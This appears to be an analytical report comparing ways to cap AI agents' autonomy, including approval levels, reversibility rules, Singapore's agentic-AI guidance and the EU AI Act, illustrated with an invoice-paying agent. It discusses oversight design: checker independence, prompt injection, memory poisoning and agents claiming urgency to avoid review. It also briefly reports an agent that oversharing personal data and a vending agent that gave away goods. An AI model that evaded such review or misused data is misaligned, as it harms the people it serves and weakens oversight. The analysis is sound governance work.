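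A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73 per cent of the sampled tool calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex goals (67 per cent) than for minimal ones (87 per cent), partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The figure also depends on what counts as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, while the designers of the fortiss mail-sorting agent classed the emails it sent as reversible.

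Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, while finance and other business fields made up at most a few per cent each. The riskiest groups of actions tended to involve security, financial transactions and medical information. One group involved retrieving patients' records and had an average risk score of 4.4. Another involved trading cryptocurrency and scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls were tests.

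Based on these results, Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require approval of every action, since that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence supports this much better for software than for high-stakes work. A programmer can test code before releasing it, and a failed test quickly shows that trust was misplaced. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in medicine, law or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. If users in those fields switched to automatic approval as readily as programmers do, they would be far less likely to notice a mistake in time.

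### The invoice agent's path to wider authority

Under the Agentic Trust Framework, the manufacturer's agent would spend its first two weeks as an Intern, reading about 185 invoices and reporting which ones it would pay. For the next four weeks, as a Junior, it would prepare about 370 payments for the clerk to approve. The agent would still meet the 95 per cent approval threshold if the clerk rejected 18 of them, so the finance director might want a stricter threshold.

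At the Senior level, the agent would pay invoices within a transaction limit and notify the clerk afterwards. The notice is useful only if the clerk reads it before 5 p.m. Eight weeks later, if the risk committee agreed, the agent could become a Principal and pay every invoice, including the $80,000 ones.

Zeltser mentions agents that pay invoices as a possible use of the matrix. The company could set Read at L4 and ledger entries, which the agent can correct itself, at L3. Spend would start at L2, with the finance director as the accountable person. Because of the risk of prompt injection, the payment system would have to enforce tight limits before Spend could rise to L3. Reasonable limits would be $5,000 per payment and no recent change to the supplier's bank details. Payments outside these limits would need approval from someone other than any clerk who changed the bank details, because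 a fraudster may have deceived that clerk.

A quarter without errors would cover about 1,200 payments and put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.25 per cent, or roughly one wrong payment a month. With a $5,000 limit, the company could probably accept that. If the finance director then forgot to renew the grant, the clerk would go back to approving all 400 payments a month.

The record would provide much less evidence about the large invoices. At five a month, the agent would need about five years to complete the 300 clean payments that put the bound at 1 per cent, and the company would almost certainly replace the model before then.

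## A rule that caps autonomy by the stakes of each action

A company that can't wait for an agent to build a track record can instead judge each action by how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) turns this into a rule for software security, where AI systems now write code, defend networks and look for weaknesses in both. The rule sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action, regardless of the agent's record.

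The five levels closely resemble Zeltser's. People do the work manually at L0, the machine advises them at L1, and a person approves each of its actions at L2. At L3 the machine acts alone within set limits, while a supervisor can stop it and audits a sample of its actions. At L4 people find out afterwards what it did, or never find out. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether someone means L2 or L3.

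### Five properties of an action

Ghanem uses "consequence" to mean the criticality of a single action. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five properties. Time-criticality compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. Adversarial exposure is high if an attacker can influence the information the machine acts on, or if the action changes the security system itself, such as its detection thresholds.

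The fifth property, verifiability, is whether something independent of the acting model can check the result. Ghanem prefers fixed software tests and mathematical proofs to a second AI model, which may have the same blind spots as the first. A second model counts only if someone has measured its independence with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{own}}}{m_{\text{planted}}},$$

where $m_{\text{own}}$ is the share of the acting model's own errors that the checker misses, and $m_{\text{planted}}$ is the share it misses among errors that someone planted independently. If a checker misses 30 per cent of the first model's errors but only 10 per cent of planted ones, $\rho$ is 3, and its approval is worth much less than its test results suggest.

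A $\rho$ near 1 indicates that the checker is independent, but it may still be inaccurate. For example, a checker that misses 60 per cent of errors, regardless of their origin, has a $\rho$ of 1. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, so a company would need to add one.

### The assignment rule

| Maximum level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | Consequence is low, undoing the action is automatic and fast, verifiability is high and adversarial exposure is low |
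| L3, bounded autonomy | Reversibility or verifiability is high and there is too little time for human review; or the action meets all the L4 conditions except one |
| L2, approved autonomy | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is enough time for an informed review |
| L1, advisory | Verifiability is low, and either consequence or adversarial exposure is high |

Ghanem always reserves some decisions for people: changing the specification or requirements, changing the limits within which a machine may act alone, accepting the remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a control, and signing off an incident. An "accountable owner" decides what counts as "low" and "high" and records the decision. This owner must be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

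In one of Ghanem's examples, sorting security alerts can run at L4. The machine adds background information, removes duplicates and ranks the alerts, but changes nothing on the network. Ghanem's rating for adversarial exposure is too low, however. An intruder's own behaviour triggers many of the alerts, so by Ghanem's definition an attacker can shape the machine's inputs. A higher rating would lower the maximum to L3.

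**Changing authentication code**, which controls who can log in, is capped at L2 because a flaw could let an attacker into every account and there is normally time for a review. The reviewer must form a view before seeing the model's reasoning, and a different model's review serves as a second input.

**Isolating a production server** means cutting a machine that serves customers off from the network, usually because it may be under attack. The maximum is L3 if the company has a tested way to restore the server automatically and L2 otherwise, which gives the company a good reason to build one. But L2 works only if someone has time to approve the action, so the L2 row no longer applies once an intruder is copying the customer database. The maximum is then L3 if an independent check is available and L1 if not.

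### The invoice agent's cap

Ghanem wrote the rule for software security, but the five properties also fit payments. Suppose the manufacturer's agent is about to pay a regular supplier $2,000 in its usual setting.

1. Consequence is low, if the finance director draws the line at $5,000.
2. Reversibility is low, because nobody looks at matched payments before the 5 p.m. cut-off.
3. The payment isn't urgent. The clerk needs about five minutes to check it, and the invoice is due in two weeks.
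4. Verifiability is high, because ordinary software can compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record.
5. Adversarial exposure is high, since anyone can send the company an invoice.

The payment fails two of the L4 conditions, so it doesn't qualify for L3, which allows an action to miss only one. It fits the L2 row because it is hard to reverse and there is time to review it. The clerk would have to approve it and, by the same reasoning, every other payment. The agent's usual setting therefore exceeds the cap.

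The company could raise the cap by changing how it pays. Suppose the payment system holds every order for a day, and the clerk can cancel any order from a daily list. If the finance director counts that as high reversibility, the $2,000 payment fails only one L4 condition and the cap rises to L3. The agent could then make payments of up to $5,000 on its own while the clerk audits a sample.

The cap for an $80,000 payment stays at L2 even with the delay, because the payment's consequence and adversarial exposure are both high. The clerk must therefore approve it.

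A recent change to a supplier's bank details lowers verifiability, because the register that the software checks may contain a fraudster's account number. The rule then caps even a $300 payment to that supplier at L1. The agent can flag the change, but the clerk has to phone the supplier and make the payment.

### Gaps in the rule

Ghanem defines time-criticality as the decision window divided by the time a review takes. The $2,000 invoice has a two-week window and a five-minute review, so its ratio is about 4,000. In the assignment rule, however, "high" time-criticality means the window is shorter than the review, which is a ratio below 1. An assessor who took the definition literally and read 4,000 as high would give this payment L3 instead of L2.

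Even in the intended sense, urgency raises the cap on autonomy. If an $80,000 payment has to leave within two minutes and the invoice matches an order, the payment qualifies for L3 because it is highly verifiable and there is no time for a review. This is dangerous because fraudsters often invent deadlines. Ghanem's description of L3 limits it to reversible actions with bounded consequences, which would exclude this payment. The assignment rule omits that restriction, and a company that adopts the rule should add it.

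The rows also overlap. If each property is either high or low, 20 of the 32 possible combinations fit exactly one row, 11 fit two, and one fits none. That last combination is an urgent action that is hard to undo and hard to check, but has low consequence and low adversarial exposure.

An $80,000 payment to a supplier with new bank details fits both the L1 and L2 rows. If the company applied the higher level, the agent would have more autonomy over this payment than over a $300 payment to the same account, which fits only L1. Applying the stricter row avoids this, with the minor drawback that it sometimes limits an urgent but harmless action to L3.

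The choice of thresholds can matter more than any of these gaps. If a finance director set the high-consequence threshold at $100,000, none of the company's payments would count as high-consequence. With the one-day hold, the agent could then make nearly all payments at L3. Recording the threshold makes such a choice visible but doesn't prevent it.

The robotics framework *ARC* bases its caps on the kind of contact a robot has with people. A robot that gives physical assistance can't go above supervised task autonomy, the third of six levels, and someone must supervise it live. These caps leave less room for argument because it is much easier to agree on whether a robot is lifting a patient than on whether $80,000 is a lot of money.

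Ghanem's rule caps autonomy even though its thresholds are adjustable. Once the owner classes an action's consequence as high, no safeguard can bring that action to L4.

### When an audit may beat approval

Ghanem doesn't assume that more human approval is safer. Ghanem would give an agent more autonomy over an action if people can undo it, an independent check exists, or delay would help an attacker. A high volume of actions is another reason for more autonomy, because people start to approve them by reflex. Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample of actions within tight limits will then catch more errors than approving each one.

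This is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose an auditor examines a share $q$ of the actions and finds a share $a$ of the errors among them, while an approver who sees every action catches a share $c$ of all errors. The audit finds more errors only if

$$qa > c.$$

An auditor who checks a 10 per cent sample and finds 90 per cent of the errors in it catches about 9 per cent of all errors. An approver would have to be very inattentive to catch fewer. But an audit can also expose wider problems, because one wrong payment in the sample may reveal a fault that affects fifty others. Audits usually find errors after the action, so they suit work that people can still undo.

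The prediction is one of four hypotheses in the paper. The others are that a checker built from the same model tends to miss that model's errors, that a different vendor's name is a poor guide to independence, and that reviewers become less independent after seeing the machine's verdict. Ghanem states what result would refute each hypothesis and cites related evidence, but reports no experiment, so the case for the rule still rests on argument.

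A company could measure part of this itself. Ghanem recommends planting faults to test reviewers, and warns that an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing its work. The manufacturer could estimate $c$ by slipping a few false invoices into the queue each month and counting how many the clerk stops.

Proper approval at L2 also takes time, because the clerk must judge each payment before seeing the agent's judgement. At five minutes each, 400 payments would take about 33 hours a month, while the five large ones would take 25 minutes.

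### Risk tiers without a ceiling

TrustX ARC, the risk-tier method of Liu and colleagues, puts an agent in the high tier if it has the top autonomy level or scores 3 on any dimension. Once another dimension scores 3, autonomy no longer affects the tier. Their sample decision-support system only advises people, but its access to regulated data puts it in the same tier as their sample physical agent, which works unattended. Lowering a high-risk agent's autonomy may make it safer, but often won't change its tier or the controls that come with it.

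Their sample payment agent also shows how much the result depends on scoring. The rubric assigns a 3 for action authority to agents that can carry out full transactions, yet this agent scores 1, the score reserved for read-only or advisory systems. It also scores 1 for reversibility, which means people can fully undo its actions. Its average score is 1.25, which counts as medium risk.

Under the rubric's wording, the manufacturer's invoice agent should score 3 for action authority and belong in the high tier. The company could still keep the agent's autonomy setting, because TrustX ARC doesn't set a maximum autonomy level for any tier.

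### A limit on irreversible acts

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a model, AAM/5C, for companies that want agents to run large computer systems. At Level 0 the system triggers nothing, at Level 1 people start scripts, and at Level 2 the system recommends actions from a fixed list and people decide. At Level 3 the system carries out actions of low or moderate criticality on its own. At Level 4, the highest, it also carries out highly critical actions on its own, but only within a bounded domain.

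Criticality mainly affects how an action is authorised. An agent can't authorise its own actions. A separate rules engine decides, another component issues a permit, and a software gate checks the permit before the action goes through. For low and moderate criticality, one permit can cover a whole class of actions in advance. Highly critical actions, which include those with a financial effect, need a new decision each time and the agreement of the other agents concerned. Software does all of this, with a target time of half a second, so an action can be authorised without a person seeing it.

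The firm limit is on irreversible actions. An agent may act alone only if the company can restore the previous state within five minutes of detecting a problem, using a method chosen beforehand. Otherwise a person must decide, however low the criticality. This too is a true cap, with no exception for urgency. But because the five minutes start at detection, the rule doesn't protect against unnoticed damage, which is also a problem with ExxonMobil's "reversible" data repairs.

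Goujon also specifies that information an agent supplies about its own plans or confidence can tighten a limit but never loosen it. In one example, a sales agent that reports poor alignment with its goals gets a lower maximum discount, but a good score doesn't raise the maximum. The same principle would stop an agent that handles invoices from escaping review by reporting that a payment is urgent.

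Under AAM/5C, a person would have to validate every payment in the manufacturer's current process, because nobody can reliably recover the money within five minutes once the bank has sent it. Goujon expects banks to want further thresholds based on risk and amount, but leaves the figures to future work. The five-minute limit is an untested design target.

If someone could spot a mistake and cancel the order in time, the one-day hold would change the result for payments of every size. A Level 4 agent could then send $80,000 with only the software's authorisation, but Ghanem's rule would still require the clerk's approval.

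## Singapore's national guidance on AI agents

Singapore's government has published advice on when an agent should wait for a person, whereas Ghanem's assignment rule and Goujon's five-minute limit are proposals by individual authors. The advice is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for telecoms, media and the digital industry. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies sent feedback, and updated the text on 5 June. No later version appears to have come out by early December.

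The framework is voluntary and has no penalties, although other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to what an agent does. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's launch announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents the framework as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA holds organisations and their staff accountable for their agents' actions, but accepts that nobody can watch every step once an organisation runs many agents, so much of its advice is about where to focus human oversight.

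### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", or scope, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions. The action-space is smallest in a sealed test environment and grows as the agent gains access to the organisation's systems and then to outside services. It also grows when the agent can change data as well as read it. An agent that operates an ordinary computer and browser has an especially large action-space because it can do almost anything a person at the keyboard could.

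IMDA also calls action-space "capabilities", which could be confused with capability in ExxonMobil's sense. IMDA has no scale for capability in that sense or for trust. But it advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, for example by starting with trained users or lower-risk systems, so a good record can count informally towards wider use.

IMDA defines an agent's autonomy by its instructions and by how much humans are involved. The instructions may prescribe a detailed procedure or leave the plan to the agent's judgement. For human involvement, IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' user roles into four degrees, leaving out the consultant role.

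| Degree of involvement | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as a database change or a payment, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, and deals with failures |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work afterwards |

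An agent can be low on one of the two parts of autonomy and high on the other. For example, an agent that follows a fixed twelve-step procedure overnight may have very little freedom in its instructions but run with no human involvement. IMDA gives no rule for combining the two parts into one level.

### Autonomy as a cause of error

IMDA advises organisations to assess how likely an agent is to fail and how much harm a failure would do before choosing a task for it. It treats autonomy as a factor in likelihood, reasoning that more autonomous agents are less predictable. Failure is also more likely when the task or system is complex, or when the agent is exposed to untrusted outside data or relies on an outside supplier. The harm depends on how much error the field can tolerate, which sensitive data and outside systems the agent can access, what it can change and whether those changes are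 easy to reverse.

This sorting is helpful because it stops an organisation from treating low autonomy as proof that a job is harmless. But autonomy also affects impact, because an error that a supervisor would catch after one step can spread through the next fifty if nobody is supervising. IMDA describes this problem elsewhere in the framework, using the example of an invented stock figure that leads to a series of wrong orders.

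A bigger gap is that the autonomy factor covers only whether the agent's instructions let it plan its own workflow or require it to follow a set procedure. Human involvement is not among the listed factors, so the unattended overnight agent would get a favourable score. IMDA says its list isn't exhaustive, so a careful assessor could add human involvement.

IMDA gives no formula for combining likelihood and impact. The simplest one multiplies them. If $p$ is the chance that an action goes wrong, $I$ is the resulting loss and $r$ is the average loss per action that the organisation will accept, the agent may act alone when

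$$p \le \frac{r}{I}.$$

Suppose a company accepts an average loss of $3 per payment. An agent could then make $300 payments alone with an error rate of up to 1 per cent. For $80,000 payments, the rate could be at most about one in 27,000. Under this formula, an agent must be more reliable when the stakes are higher, but no payment is too large for full autonomy if the agent is reliable enough.

It could come close in practice, because an organisation would need to make about 80,000 consecutive payments without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is that low. IMDA doesn't ask for this evidence. Each organisation decides for itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable, much as in ExxonMobil's procedure.

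### When a person should approve

IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints at which an agent needs a person's approval, and suggests four reasons for having one:

- The stakes are high. Examples are edits to sensitive data, final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare and law, and actions that could create legal liability.
- The action is irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
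- Something is unusual, as when an agent opens a database outside its job or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user has set a limit, for instance on purchases above a certain amount.

The framework comes closest to an autonomy cap in its advice on healthcare and law. A hospital that followed this advice would have a person make the final decision on each treatment, however good the agent's record. But the wording is softer than a cap. Organisations "should" define checkpoints, which "can include" the examples, so a hospital could choose other checkpoints and still claim to follow the framework.

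It is also unclear what counts as a final decision. If an agent ranks 300 patients for 20 appointments and a doctor signs the list, the agent may have effectively decided who gets an appointment before the doctor saw the list. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, addresses this problem in hiring by requiring a person to approve both the shortlist and the final choice.

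IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending messages, which is stricter than some existing practice. Under this guidance, the fortiss mail-sorting agent would need approval for every email it sends, a checkpoint its designers had rejected.

### Checking the people who approve

IMDA expects automation bias to become a bigger concern as agents improve. It recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. If an agent proposes a complicated plan, the reviewer may do better to edit it than to accept or reject it as written. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting.

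Reviewers also need training in how agents typically fail, and enough knowledge of the field to judge the work. For example, someone who cannot program would struggle to judge an agent's code. IMDA warns reviewers not to treat the agent's written reasoning as a faithful explanation of what it did. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

IMDA suggests auditing the people who review agents' actions. An organisation can measure how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change an action, then look for anyone whose pattern differs sharply from the rest. Reviewers who answer very quickly or rarely reject or change an action may be rubber-stamping.

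The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If an agent gets a share $e$ of its actions wrong, and the reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors and never rejects a correct action, the override rate is $ec$. This rate is 0.9 per cent if the agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors, but also if the agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches only 9 per cent of them. The planted errors that Ghanem recommends would distinguish these two cases.

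Organisations can also reduce the number of approval requests. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, may read files without approval but must ask before it edits them, and permission to edit lasts for one session. Permission to run a type of command can last much longer. This spares programmers repeated questions, but one careless approval can allow many later actions. CodeBuddy therefore asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if the programmer has approved similar ones.

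### Limits that companies set for themselves

Companies in the framework's case studies made firmer choices than its general advice requires. Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells software for automating office work, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. To set the agent's autonomy, the company first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

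| Tier and share of requests | Examples | The agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Resolves the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| Tier 2, 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
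| Tier 3, 10% | Releases of software into live use, security changes, changes to permissions | None |

Like Ghanem, Dayos derives the autonomy level from the stakes. Tier 3 is a strict cap, since the agent may not act there even with an engineer's approval. But the cap is one company's choice, which IMDA offers as an example without asking others to copy it. Dayos also expects to reconsider the cap for some actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work in practice.

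Tier 1 looks riskier than Dayos suggests. The company regards every action in it as reversible, but if an impostor obtains a password reset, changing the password again won't recover any files the impostor has already copied. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help either, because the impostor would be the one confirming. The boundary with Tier 3 is also unclear, since granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing software saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate for the agent.

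At Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking subsidiary, staff write memos that explain where a client's wealth came from, using tax filings, company reports and property records. AI agents now extract the information, draft the memo and check it. They run only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot accept a client or make a credit or risk decision.

People review the output at critical points, including after the agents assess the financial documents, and designated reviewers give the final approval. The earlier review helps because a wrong figure is easier to find beside its source than in a finished memo. Omissions are harder to catch because the memo may still look complete. If an agent overlooks a large loan in the notes to an annual report, a reviewer would have to return to the report to discover it.

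The drug company MSD, known as Merck in the United States, instead grades the agents themselves on five levels of agency. The levels are based on permissions, human oversight and access to data, so each one combines scope with autonomy. Low-level agents get a light review, mid-level agents go through an impact assessment, and higher-level agents go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate.

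MSD will not enable higher levels of autonomy until it has software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. By default, it also confines agents that come with another company's software to that software, whatever their level of autonomy.

The level of agency may be a poor guide to the stakes. MSD uses agents to speed up work on clinical trial protocols. An agent that only drafts text could rank low on agency, even though a wrong dose in a protocol could harm patients if human reviewers missed it. The first question in Dayos's method would reveal this risk.

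### The advice on OpenClaw

IMDA also applied the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use as a personal assistant through chat programs such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw launched with few security controls. IMDA's concerns include weak access control, exposure of sensitive data, unsafe third-party add-ons and attacks that plant false information in the agent's memory.

IMDA advises organisations not to run OpenClaw "as-is" in mission-critical environments, which it says include systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. It suggests using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with unrestricted access, and warns against installing OpenClaw on a main work computer that holds sensitive data.

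This is firmer than most of the framework, but it is still a recommendation, and it concerns OpenClaw's default settings more than autonomy. A bank that tightened the settings could follow the wording and still run OpenClaw at a high level of autonomy. Under other parts of the advice, organisations should match autonomy to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is, and avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods.

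Like AWS, IMDA prefers controls outside the agent, and it recommends using them to enforce human approval. Before deployment, the organisation should attempt forbidden actions and confirm that the system blocks them. This test takes little effort, and a company could reasonably run it on any agent.

### Testing without sector-specific validation

IMDA recommends testing every agent before deployment. The tests should check whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, uses the right tools and handles errors, and they should be run repeatedly in realistic conditions. IMDA doesn't require a hospital, law firm or bank to produce separate evidence for its own field.

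The framework describes a trial in which Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer. One possible use was helping citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning sometimes treated these details as relevant, or treated passing on all the information it had as a requirement. A test that measured only completed applications could have missed this.

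In October 2026 the government made general testing easier by launching a starter kit for testing agents, as Chee reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). The kit takes organisations through four steps, which include identifying risks and designing tests. There is also a new accreditation programme for companies that test AI on behalf of others, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. An accredited tester could make an organisation's evidence more credible, but accrediting the tester does not validate an agent for surgery or lending.

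### What the financial regulator expects

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued separate guidelines on AI risk for the financial sector on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Boards and senior managers must set out how much risk they will accept and who is accountable for it.

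Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that the guidelines cover AI agents. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and institutions' capabilities in October 2028.

MAS's supervisory expectations are not binding, but banks have good reason to take them seriously. MAS lets each institution decide how to meet them based on the nature and scale of its AI use, so a fixed cap on autonomy would fit badly with its approach.

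Ang and Samynathan explain in *Fintech 2026* that MAS's November 2025 consultation draft had institutions rate AI by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. Reliance included the degree of human involvement, which is missing from IMDA's list of risk factors. A bank using the draft's method would therefore have rated an unattended agent as riskier than an identical one whose work people check.

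MAS plans to consult the sector in 2027 on whether it needs further guidance, so more specific rules for agents may follow. In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes as a proposed framework. The paper covers how to authorise an agent's actions, when to involve a person and what to record, according to Fintech News Singapore.

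Outside finance, the government's position in October was that existing guidelines already applied to agents while it reviewed the safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). CNA's headline account of the minister's answer, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), gives no date for new rules, and the review could still end in voluntary guidance.

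### The invoice agent under Singapore's guidance

The manufacturer's agent passes mismatches to a clerk and pays everything else, so it fits the degree "Agent operates, human approves". One of IMDA's examples for that degree is requiring approval for payments above a set amount. The company has set no such amount, so the agent can pay $300 or $80,000 without approval if it finds no mismatch.

The list of checkpoints seems stricter, because it treats payments in general as irreversible. On that reading, the clerk would have to approve all 400 payments a month. IMDA doesn't reconcile the two passages. Its warning about fatigued reviewers supports using a threshold, perhaps $5,000, and the company can set one because both passages are only advice.

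The risk assessment would understate the risk from the agent's autonomy. It would rate that autonomy as low because the agent follows a fixed procedure, even though nobody looks at matched payments before the bank sends them. The rest of the assessment would indicate more risk, because outsiders write the invoices that the agent reads, and financial transactions are IMDA's own example of work in which errors do more harm.

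Another case study suggests that a cap on total payments would be a useful extra control. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director declares a maximum total, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. The manufacturer could set a monthly ceiling of $735,000, 5 per cent above its usual total, to stop an agent that began paying hundreds of invoices twice.

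It would not stop the fraud, because the company already owed the supplier $80,000 and sending that money to a false account leaves the monthly total unchanged. The company would still need the clerk to approve the first payment after a change of bank details, a payment it could define as unusual under IMDA's checkpoints. If the clerk was ill that day, IMDA's default would hold the payment.

IMDA also advises that users should not give an agent more authority than they have. If the clerk may sign for payments of up to $10,000, an agent acting for the clerk should have the same limit. The agent should have its own identity so that the company can tell its payments from the clerk's. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers in November 2026 not to give agents their login details, according to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026).

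The MAS guidelines would apply to the manufacturer's bank if it operated in Singapore, but not to the manufacturer. MAS is also developing a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. If the mandate included a spending limit, the bank could reject an $80,000 order from an agent authorized to spend only $10,000, even if the manufacturer's own controls had failed.

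## The EU AI Act: obligations set by use, without autonomy levels

Unlike Singapore's voluntary guidance, the EU's AI Act is binding law. Its duties depend mainly on what an AI system is for, and much less on how freely it acts. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the legal definition of an AI system, which covers machines "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This includes both software that waits for a click before every step and software that runs unattended for a month. The Act doesn't name those levels or attach duties to them.

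The Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories. The highest covers nine banned practices listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. These bans apply whether the software acts or only advises. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency rules so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no duties on the rest, which the Commission says were an estimated 85 per cent of AI systems when it prepared the law.

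### Two routes into the high-risk category

Product safety law is one route to high-risk status. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law already requires an outside body to assess that product. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. Medical devices also have their own rules.

The other route is a list in Annex III of the Act. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named in each area count. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a full new law.

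The "provider", usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, decides whether the system is high-risk, and national authorities supervise that decision. The test is the system's intended purpose, which authorities determine from its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how to apply this test.

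Under these draft guidelines, human involvement can matter only for an exemption, not for whether a system's purpose is on the list. A provider may exempt a listed system that does a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for a person's assessment or improves work that a person has finished. The exemption is not available if the system profiles people. The European Commission adds that a provider can't take a system out of the category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

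On most autonomy scales, by contrast, adding an approval step moves an agent to a lower level. Under the Act, the approval step is one of the duties that come with the high-risk label, so it can't also be a reason to remove that label.

### The duties that follow

A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, write instructions for the organisations that use it and register it in an EU database. Before it goes on the market, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification later can require a new assessment.

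Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. This is a form of sector-specific validation, since the evidence has to fit the system's intended purpose. However, Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, so it does not settle whether 92 per cent is appropriate for mortgage decisions.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that accuracy is a poor measure for many agents. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single answer is clearly correct.

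Gardhouse and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock competently, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. A test of how accurately the agent ordered drinks would have missed these failures. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness is closer to the real concern but hard to achieve in an agent.

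### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). A system that refuses loan applicants by itself therefore needs stronger oversight than one that sends a score to a loan officer, although both are high-risk. The Act has no table showing how much stronger that oversight must be.

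The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. Either way, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives advice for a person's decision;
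- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The power to override suits software that displays a score, because a loan officer can ignore the score. It suits an agent less well, because if someone stops an agent after it has sent 120 of 200 rejection letters, 120 applicants have already been rejected. A safe state can also be hard to define, since an agent that halts while moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither.

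Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A bank could comply while running a credit agent with a human on the loop, if the oversight were strong enough for the agent's degree of autonomy. EU data protection law may require more, because it has its own provision on human intervention in automated decisions.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring a graduated choice of oversight for each instance of an agent's work, and says no existing software for enforcing rules at runtime can deliver this. Such oversight would be sensible for an agent whose actions range from querying a database to refusing a mortgage. But the article only requires measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, which a provider could plausibly do once for the whole system.

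The rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, is much stricter than the general oversight duties and, unlike them, caps autonomy. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

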